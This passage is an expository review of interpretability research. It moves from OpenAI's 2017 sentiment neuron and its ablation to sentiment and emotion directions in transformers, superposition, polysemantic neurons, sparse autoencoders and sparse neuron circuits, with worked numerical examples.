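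Radford and colleagues did not test either guess. They describe the sentiment neuron as a scaled-up example of what Karpathy and colleagues had found. The quotation and line-position neurons fit the idea that gates encourage this kind of storage, but every neuron in those networks had gates, and Karpathy could interpret only about 5 per cent of them. Radford and colleagues also mention word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, in which small groups of the numbers are closely tied to particular tasks. Word2vec has no gates, so gates are probably not the whole explanation.

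The later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018) adds a second network whose best neuron scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB, so the first neuron was probably not a fluke of one training run. But both networks were multiplicative LSTMs whose settings differed only in how their weights were expressed, so the second result does not help decide between the two guesses. It also offers little support for OpenAI's broader belief that such neurons are "a general property of certain large neural networks" trained to predict what comes next.

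## What happened when the sentiment neuron was removed

OpenAI compared the sentiment neuron with all 4,096 neurons, but not with the other 4,095 alone. Donnelly and Roegiest, of the Toronto software company Kira Systems, made that comparison in 2019 in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*.

They used the weights OpenAI had released and fitted a linear classifier in the same way, on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Amazon customer reviews and full-length IMDB reviews. Then they fitted the classifier again without the sentiment neuron, and once more with only that neuron.

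| Accuracy (%) | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so the other neurons hold nearly all the information about sentiment that a linear classifier can use. On the treebank, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, and Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the neuron hinders the classifier there. But the treebank's test set has only about 1,800 sentences, so the rise amounts to a net gain of two correctly classified sentences.

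A classifier using only the sentiment neuron was about three points less accurate than one using all the neurons on the three collections of short texts, and 0.8 points less accurate on IMDB. OpenAI had published the neuron's own accuracy only for IMDB, where the gap is smallest. On the treebank, the single-neuron classifier made about 39 per cent more errors than the one using all the neurons.

### Other neurons that predict sentiment

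Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted a classifier to each individual neuron, on the treebank and on IMDB. Many neurons predicted sentiment poorly, but a few did nearly as well as the sentiment neuron. They plotted these results but gave no numbers for those few, so it is hard to say how close they came.

Next they deleted each neuron in turn and refitted the classifier. The best treebank score, 92.15 per cent, came from deleting a neuron that was barely better than chance on its own. They concluded that some neurons make the classifier less accurate. Luck is a simpler explanation, because the classifier got seven more sentences right than it did with the full set, and this was the best of 4,096 attempts. Deleting several of these supposedly harmful neurons together brought no substantial improvement, as one would expect if the individual gains were luck.

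The researchers then deleted neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the highest weights in the full classifier. Treebank accuracy stayed above the sentiment neuron's level until only about 100 neurons remained, then dropped steeply. The paper does not specify whether "highest" refers to the absolute size of a weight or to its signed value. If it means absolute size, the last 100 were the neurons least useful to the classifier. If it means signed value, they would include the strongest indicators of negative sentiment, and the result would be less surprising.

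In a further test that avoids this ambiguity, Donnelly and Roegiest drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons and fitted a treebank classifier to each. Most of these classifiers were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, whose 88.52 per cent fell in the lower tail of a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Each set had a 2.4 per cent chance of including the sentiment neuron, so about 976 of the 1,000 would have lacked it.

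### Comparing one neuron with a hundred

A set of 100 neurons can classify sentiment better than the sentiment neuron even if each of the 100 is a weak classifier on its own. Suppose 101 neurons each classify 55 per cent of reviews correctly, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would then be right about 84 per cent of the time, or about 98 per cent if each neuron were right 60 per cent of the time. Real neurons make overlapping mistakes, which lowers these figures, but a fitted classifier can give the better neurons more weight.

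The random sets therefore show that information about sentiment is widely spread. To judge whether the sentiment neuron is ordinary, we have to compare it with other single neurons, and it was at or near the top. The classifiers also had thousands of labelled sentences to learn 100 weights from. With only a dozen labelled examples, as in one of OpenAI's tests, a single strong neuron might well do better than 100 weak ones.

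### Deleting a neuron from a classifier or from the network

Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs but left it in the language model that processed each review. The other 4,095 neurons receive its output at every character, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it.

Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted a new classifier after each deletion, so it could make up for the loss by giving other neurons more weight. The original classifier would probably have done much worse without the sentiment neuron, which had by far the largest weight. The experiment therefore tests whether information about sentiment is available elsewhere, but doesn't show whether the network needs the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest see their result as agreeing with DeepMind's deletion experiments on image classifiers, but DeepMind ran a different test,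 in which it set neurons to zero inside the running network.

Researchers could run that test by holding the sentiment neuron at zero for every character and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. If the network relies on the neuron to carry sentiment forward, its predictions should worsen most where the next word depends on sentiment. Researchers could also fit a classifier to the other neurons while the sentiment neuron is held at zero. If the classifier's accuracy stayed near 92 per cent, those neurons would not depend on the sentiment neuron for their information.

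The study therefore refutes OpenAI's statement that one number holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but its figures confirm that the neuron predicts sentiment. The study did not test whether fixing the neuron's value changes the text that the network writes. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes using the neuron in that way, setting it to +1 or −1 so that a network writes fake reviews with a chosen sentiment.

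### The effect of adding one word

Radford and colleagues had suspected that their network gave too much weight to the last few sentences of a long review. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test review and, in a separate run, "Terrible". Because IMDB reviews are about ten times as long as the others, they also tried adding ten such words to those. They compared OpenAI's method, which uses the final cell states, with a classifier that uses each neuron's average over the whole text.

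| Accuracy (%) | Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB (ten words added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state, nothing added | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Final state, "Wonderful" | 52.17 | 57.22 | 77.06 | 50.30 |
| Final state, "Terrible" | 72.16 | 59.52 | 48.01 | 53.17 |
| Average state, nothing added | 88.03 | 82.97 | 89.52 | 92.82 |
| Average state, "Wonderful" | 89.13 | 82.88 | 90.05 | 89.73 |
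| Average state, "Terrible" | 89.02 | 83.63 | 90.98 | 92.68 |

About half of the treebank's sentences are positive, so a classifier that labelled every sentence positive would score close to 52 per cent. On IMDB, adding a single word lowered accuracy by less than two points.

Averaging helps because a short addition makes up little of the text. If a neuron stays at −0.8 for the 100 characters of a negative review and then jumps to 0.8 for the ten characters of an added space and "Wonderful", its final value looks positive, but its average is (100 × −0.8 + 10 × 0.8)/110, or about −0.65, which still looks negative. However, averaging lowers accuracy on ordinary short reviews. Giving the classifier both the final and the average values raised its accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews to 93.86 per cent, but its treebank accuracy fell to 53.93 per cent when "Wonderful" was added.

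This experiment tested the whole final state, because the classifier used all 4,096 neurons. The sentiment neuron probably contributed to the failure, since it has a large weight and its value changes sharply at words such as "best". Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the test with that neuron alone or without it, so how much it contributed is unknown. The test is also slightly unfair, because a one-sentence review that now ends in "Terrible" is arguably less favourable than the one people labelled.

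How concentrated sentiment appears also depends on whether researchers use the neurons' average or final values. The classifier gave sizeable weights to more neurons when it used averages. Both versions failed on many of the same reviews, often ones that express an opinion indirectly. One such review describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others in a blender.

### Sentiment neurons in retrained networks

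A sentiment neuron appeared again when other groups trained the network from scratch. One of them, NVIDIA, used the same design and Amazon reviews. According to *sentiment discovery*, the notes that accompany its code, a classifier with an L1 penalty scored 91.27 per cent on the treebank using 107 neurons, and the best neuron alone scored 86.71 per cent. This gap of about 4.6 points is larger than the one Donnelly and Roegiest found in OpenAI's network, so here too a single neuron held only part of the information.

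According to the notes, training sometimes produces a neuron that is high for positive reviews and sometimes one that is high for negative reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy, and its sentiment neuron had the opposite sign from OpenAI's. The sign doesn't matter, because if a neuron's stored value and output change sign, and the weights that use its output do too, the network makes exactly the same predictions. The sign presumably depends on the random weights at the start of training.

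Donnelly and Roegiest call the neuron an artefact of the network's architecture. The reproductions make a fluke very unlikely, but they don't establish that the architecture is responsible, because the networks also shared their training text and task. Puri, Kirby and colleagues give the full account of NVIDIA's work in *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), which is mainly about speed. They used 128 graphics processors to cut training from a month to about four hours. They also trained a network with 8,192 neurons, which reached 93.8 per cent on the treebank, but they reported accuracy only for the whole state, so it is unclear whether one neuron was as prominent in the larger network.

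### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Most language models are now transformers, which have no forget gates. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them, and attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers with up to 2.8 billion weights. They wrote short artificial film reviews that differed only in an adjective and a verb, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed" or "horrible" and "hated". They used five methods to find a direction that separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones. The simplest was to average the residual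 stream over each group and subtract one average from the other.

In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, the five directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Each direction had weight on many entries of the residual stream, so none was a sentiment neuron. The researchers had expected this, because nothing in a transformer's design favours storing a quantity in a single entry.

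The value along the direction also depended on context. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" started out negative and usually became positive in later layers. This happened in 78 to 100 per cent of 27 test cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

To test whether the models use the direction, the team swapped its value between a positive and a negative text and left everything else unchanged. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the sentiment direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8. A positive text gives (2, 1), which scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A negative text gives (1, −2), which scores −1. To give the negative text the positive text's score, the team adds three times the direction, which gives (2.8, 0.4). The model then continues its computation from those numbers.

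They counted how often this swap reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights:

| How the researchers found the direction | Artificial reviews reversed (%) | Treebank phrases reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the largest effect on the model's answer | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Subtracting averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Fitting a linear classifier | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Clustering | 72.7 | 14.8 |
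| Choosing at random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

All the methods did far better than a random direction. Changing one quantity in one layer reversed more than half of the treebank answers, even though the search had used only artificial reviews. The other methods had less than a third of that effect on real phrases. The team regards these directions as noisy estimates of a single one. If so, small errors in the estimate make a large difference, and a direction that separates positive from negative text well may only roughly approximate what the model uses.

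A later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), reports a fuller deletion test on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The team used only treebank sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100 per cent. Setting the sentiment direction to its average at every token and in every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. A similar deletion on IMDB reviews reduced it from 100 to 57 per cent. Deleting random directions instead changed accuracy on the treebank sentences by less than one point, so the drop was not a general effect of deleting directions.

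Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the running model and then examined that same model's answers, without fitting a new classifier that could use whatever information remained. Their result is evidence that the model relies on the direction, though a new classifier might still have found traces of sentiment elsewhere, as Donnelly and Roegiest's did. The 2017 neuron was never tested in this way.

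The experiments also showed that the model stores some sentiment at punctuation marks. Deleting the direction only at commas reduced treebank accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half the drop caused by deleting it everywhere. In short stories about characters who love or hate parties, the full stops mattered more when the researchers inserted irrelevant text after the opinion. With 22 extra tokens, changing the information at the full stops had 15 per cent more effect than changing it at the phrases stating the opinion. The value of OpenAI's neuron had also shifted at the ends of sentences.

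Part of OpenAI's finding therefore carries over to transformers. Sentiment behaves largely like a single quantity that researchers can read and change, but many numbers in the residual stream together represent it.

### Emotion neurons in recent models

Some researchers still look for individual neurons, usually in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention layers. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched two Llama 3.1 models for neurons that respond to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They measured how often each neuron was active in dialogue expressing each emotion, and selected the 1 per cent whose activity was most unevenly divided among the six emotions.

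In the model with 8 billion weights, the groups ranged from 1,070 neurons for surprise to 1,882 for anger. Selecting 1 per cent of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons gives about 4,600, but the six groups add up to 9,069. The average selected neuron must therefore belong to about two groups, so the label "disgust neuron" is imprecise. The anger and disgust groups overlapped by 48 per cent.

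Deleting the disgust group from the running model cut its accuracy at recognising disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. But deleting the happiness group had almost no effect on recognition of happiness, and deleting the anger group slightly improved recognition of anger. In the larger model, with 70 billion weights, deleting the disgust group had almost no effect on recognition of disgust, while deleting the surprise group lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate when deletion has no effect, but a selection method that picked the wrong neurons would also produce this result. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also warn that ordinary neuron deletion can give counterintuitive results, which makes such claims hard to verify.

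Models that process speech give more consistent results. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three of these models and found that deactivating the neurons selected for one emotion mostly harmed recognition of that emotion. Amplifying those neurons pushed the models' answers towards that emotion.

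The number of neurons involved may be fairly small. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), setting the top two to four neurons in each layer to zero sharply reduced a model's score along an emotion direction, and deleting up to 128 per layer reduced it only slightly more. Across all layers, though, even two to four per layer is many more than one neuron. The score measures the model's internal activity, so it does not show how much less emotional the model's writing became.

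Emotions may also differ in how widely a network spreads them. Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, examined 768 neurons in a multilingual model they trained to classify emotions. Many neurons varied moderately with joy, while a few varied sharply with sadness. But they did not delete any neurons, and the model classified emotions poorly, scoring 0.35 to 0.44 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

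### Emotion directions in recent models

Other recent work starts from directions in a model's activations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion, averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

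They then steered the model while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's Elo score, a rating based on the model's choices, by 212 points on average. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 directions, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly each emotion had been associated with the model's preferences before steering. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

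A single scale from negative to positive misses many differences between emotions. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) derived emotion directions from 211,225 labelled texts and found that the directions form a rough circle in two dimensions. One dimension is valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant and is close to what OpenAI called sentiment, and the other is arousal, which separates excitement from calm. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) cites the sentiment neuron as early work and notes that later analysis suggested emotional content is spread across many neurons.

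Controls have improved since OpenAI's steering experiment. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) builds a direction by subtracting the average activations on negative passages from the average on positive ones. Some of its experiments compare this direction with random ones.

The emotion directions in Claude also differ from the 2017 neuron, which stored sentiment from one character of text to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant at the current token and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any character feels. The model can still recover that information from earlier tokens through its attention heads.

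## Why one neuron can respond to several concepts, and when one neuron is enough

### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, has a neuron, unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, that responds to both cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents it as one of several neurons that "represent strange mixtures of ideas". The researchers used optimisation to create images that activate the neuron strongly, as Google's team had done for its cat neuron. Optimisation usually produces a single image, which may show only one of the things a neuron responds to, so they created several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars.

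Images optimised to make unit 55 fire contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues from these images that the neuron is not just detecting a visual cue that cats and cars share, such as a pair of round, shiny spots that could be eyes or headlights. Optimisation adds something to an image only if it makes the neuron fire more, so a neuron that responded only to shiny spots should yield images of shiny spots, without whiskers or bonnets.

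This is good evidence against a simple shared cue, though the researchers judged the images only by looking at them. The term that makes the images differ can also introduce unrelated details, such as the eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*. But photographs of cats and of cars also activate the neuron, so the mixture is not just a product of the method.

Olah and colleagues also traced how such mixtures arise. An earlier layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its window with car windows at the top. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and instead spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be due to difficulty in telling them apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition, and suggested that it lets a network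 represent more things than it has neurons.

### How two neurons can store three features

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network received a list of features, meaning properties of the input that are either absent or present to some degree. It had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then recover the original list.

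Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two neurons. The network can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store the features that are present, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. (This last step is a standard function called a ReLU.)

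If only A is present, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for A is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. The reading for B is 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and C's is the same. These false readings are interference, and here they do no harm because the ReLU turns them into zeros. When several features are present, the interference does matter:

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C | Total squared error |
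|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C, which causes an error of 1 whenever C is present. Which arrangement is better depends on how often the features occur. If each is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two of them coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. The average error is then about 0.00015 if all three features share the two neurons and 0.01 if C is ignored. If each feature is present half the time, ignoring C is slightly better, with an average error of 0.5 compared with 0.56 for sharing.

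The ReLU is essential. For equally important features that occur one at a time at full strength, and with no added constants, the loss that Elhage and colleagues derived simplifies to:

loss = Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum penalizes failing to store features, and the second penalizes interference. With three directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart, every product Wᵢ · Wⱼ is −0.5, so both sums are zero. Without the ReLU, each of the six ordered pairs would add 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Leaving out one feature adds only 1, so a network without the ReLU does better to drop one.

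Trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two numbers to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

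A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, so larger layers have room for many more features. Features that never occur together can share neurons with especially little interference, which may be why InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to both cars and animals.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear" how far their results generalise to real networks, but Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found an example in the Pythia language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they looked for neurons that respond to phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of its separate words. Many neurons seemed to detect a phrase almost perfectly, but when tested on more text, they also fired for a wide range of unrelated phrases. Adding together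 the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

For example, suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 3 on "social security". The first also has an activation of 5 on "prime factors", and the other two each have an activation of 5 on a different phrase. Added across the three neurons, the activations total 9 for "social security" and 5 for each of the other phrases, even though each neuron responds more strongly to something other than "social security".

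### Why some concepts get their own neuron

Even if networks can store features in any direction, neurons sometimes match concepts. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing influences on whether a feature aligns with a single neuron. Superposition makes this alignment less likely, but many layers apply a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately, which makes the alignment useful.

The two stored numbers in the example above have no such function, so rotating all three directions by the same angle would leave every reading unchanged. A transformer's residual stream has no such function either. This fits the finding that sentiment lies along a direction in transformers but had its own neuron in OpenAI's 2017 network, whose gates acted on each neuron separately.

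The toy networks also tended to give each important feature its own number and have less important features share numbers. On this account, sentiment was a good candidate for its own neuron in a network trained on reviews, but nobody has tested this explanation on OpenAI's network.

Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a network's random starting weights can produce them even when it has enough neurons for every feature. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the researcher has not recognised the single concept it responds to. For example, a neuron that fired for down jackets, vacuum flasks and double glazing could be responding to insulation.

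A neuron in a language model may appear to respond to several concepts because it detects a word with several senses. If a neuron fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers, standard measures count two concepts, but the neuron may only be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with several senses in nine language models. Activations were consistently more similar for the same word in different senses than for different words that share a meaning. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

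The effect is real, but it seems to explain only a small part of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard measure in GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the neurons previously classed as polysemantic no longer counted as such. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. Word senses also can't explain why a neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats and cars.

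### How a neuron's strongest examples can mislead

A researcher who looks only at what activates a neuron most may miss that it is polysemantic. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this with Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran about 625,000 sentences through the model and recorded the 768 numbers in its final layer that represent each whole sentence. They treated each number as a neuron and listed the ten sentences that activated it most.

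The sentences from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meanings of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, including the destruction of a bomber in 1940 and a proposal for a football stadium in 2006. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would probably have given the neuron a confident but incomplete label.

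The researchers then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two people looked for a pattern in each list of sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists, compared with 14 per cent of the random selections. However, the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Lists for random directions contained patterns just as often as lists for neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had found with images.

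Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to differences between the text collections. Sentences from each collection produce distinctive activations in BERT, so a neuron's top examples in Quora and in Wikipedia come from different regions of activation space. Sentences within a small region resemble each other, so the top examples from any one collection seem to share a theme.

Some relationships between neurons and words held across collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27.0 per cent of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels and 22.7 per cent in one of the Wikipedia collections. Only 7.4 per cent of pairs showed a steady trend in both.

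These "neurons" were entries of the residual stream, so it is not surprising that they did no better than random directions. Neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward layers can be similarly misleading. Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one such neuron in the smallest Pythia model were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe". The neuron also fires for "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases.

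The weaker activations that such lists leave out can also be responses to a different concept. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 8 and 10 on cats and between 3 and 5 on cars. Its top examples would all be cats, and a threshold of 6 would make it look like a cat detector.

Haider and colleagues propose that concepts often occupy separate ranges like these. They recorded activations in language models for several sets of labelled text, including news stories about world affairs, sport, business and technology. Each neuron's activations for a topic formed a rough bell curve, and in the most responsive neurons the curves for different topics often had different centres. The researchers then tried to make the models fail on one topic by setting many neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that topic.

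| Change in accuracy on news stories (percentage points) | Chosen topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, neurons always set to zero | −87.1 | −15.5 |
| GPT-2, only within the topic's range | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.2, neurons always set to zero | −93.4 | −66.0 |
| Llama 3.2, only within the topic's range | −93.5 | −48.4 |

Using ranges reduced the harm to other topics in both models. But Llama still lost 48 points on topics the researchers were trying to preserve, so its ranges must overlap considerably. The units were entries of the residual stream, and the researchers changed 30 to 50 per cent of them at once, so the result does not show that any one neuron has a clean range for each concept.

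### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

For a list of activations x, a typical sparse autoencoder computes a much longer list of features f, then uses it to rebuild x:

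f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between x and its rebuilt version, while a penalty on f or a fixed limit keeps most features at zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and each x is approximately a sum of a few of these directions.

The three-feature example shows why this can work. If A, B and C are rare, they usually occur alone, so nearly all pairs of activations lie along three lines 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three features can describe most pairs with one active feature, but only if its directions match those lines. If the features often occurred together, the points would fill the space between the lines and the original directions would be harder to find. As *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains, superposition needs rare features, so a method that assumes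 rarity is a natural choice.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One autoencoder divided the layer's activity into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, and activating it made the model write Arabic.

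The features generally did not correspond to single neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on different models and found that the features from one model resembled features from another more than they resembled neurons in their own model. This suggests that the features reflect something about language that separate models learn, and that each model's neurons mix them differently.

But the number of features an autoencoder finds depends partly on its size, which researchers choose. When Bricken and colleagues increased the size from 512 features to more than 131,000, some features split into several narrower ones. A feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three. Researchers therefore can't use an autoencoder to determine how many concepts a neuron responds to, because a larger one may divide the same activity more finely.

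The features can also be polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18 to 36 per cent of the features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. One of these features fired for 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. They interpret it as encoding the form of words rather than their meaning, but a feature that responds to so many words can hardly be detecting the form of any one of them.

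### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seem to respond to just one thing. They fitted linear classifiers to the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and limited how many neurons each classifier could use. When the limit was one, they could find the single neuron that best detected a concept. They tested more than 100 properties of text, including its language, its parts of speech and the occupations of people it mentions.

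The best candidates for dedicated neurons responded to properties of a whole passage, and most were in the middle layers. One neuron was active almost only on French text, another on patents and a third on Go code. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fired on it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues had expected such neurons because a model can use this kind of information at every word, so it may be worth avoiding interference from other concepts.

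They then set single neurons to zero. Removing a French neuron from the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised its loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. Loss on other text hardly changed in either model. The smallest model therefore relied on the neuron specifically for French, but it kept most of its ability to predict French text without it. In the largest model, other neurons presumably carried most of the same information.

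These neurons come closer to the popular idea of a concept neuron than the 2012 cat neuron did, but Gurnee and colleagues emphasise that it is hard to prove a neuron responds to only one thing. Their French neuron also fires for French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would not include it.

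A neuron can score well as a detector of one concept and still respond often to another. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers and scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activity in the raw counts. Most of the rest came from section headings, which are much more common than titles but made up only a small share of the non-title text in the test.

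Gurnee and colleagues found that some properties, such as facts about people, became easier to detect with single neurons as models grew. But a larger model may also replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For instance, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet instead of one neuron for text in capitals.

### Small groups of neurons

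Even if few neurons have a single meaning, a model might use only a small number of neurons for a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They had Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured how much the model still preferred the correct verb:

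faithfulness = (score with only the chosen neurons − score with none) / (score of the intact model − score with none)

Suppose the intact model's preference for "are" over "is" scores 5, and setting every neuron to its average reduces it to 1. If the score is 4.8 when only the chosen neurons keep their normal values, their faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The researchers also set only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

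About 200 of roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The count treats the same neuron at two words in a sentence as two neurons. It took about as many sparse autoencoder features to do equally well.

Earlier studies needed many more neurons than autoencoder features to explain a model's behavior, partly because they used the output of each feed-forward layer, where the neurons' activations have already been mixed together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which reduced the number of neurons needed about a hundredfold. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

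This weakens the case that researchers need autoencoders to find compact explanations, but it does not show that each of the 200 neurons represents one concept. A neuron that responds to plural subjects, Korean text and web addresses could be just as useful in this test as one that responds only to plural subjects, because the test sentences contain no Korean or web addresses. The explanation also uses 200 neurons for one rule of grammar, which is far more than one neuron per concept.

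Arora and colleagues also studied how an instruction-following version of the model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, an automatic search picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

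Rescaling the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, on most of the 50 questions. A single neuron can therefore control an answer even when many others contribute to it. But the questions were all about state capitals, so the experiment does not show what the neuron does in other text. The group also contained three other neurons with similar descriptions.

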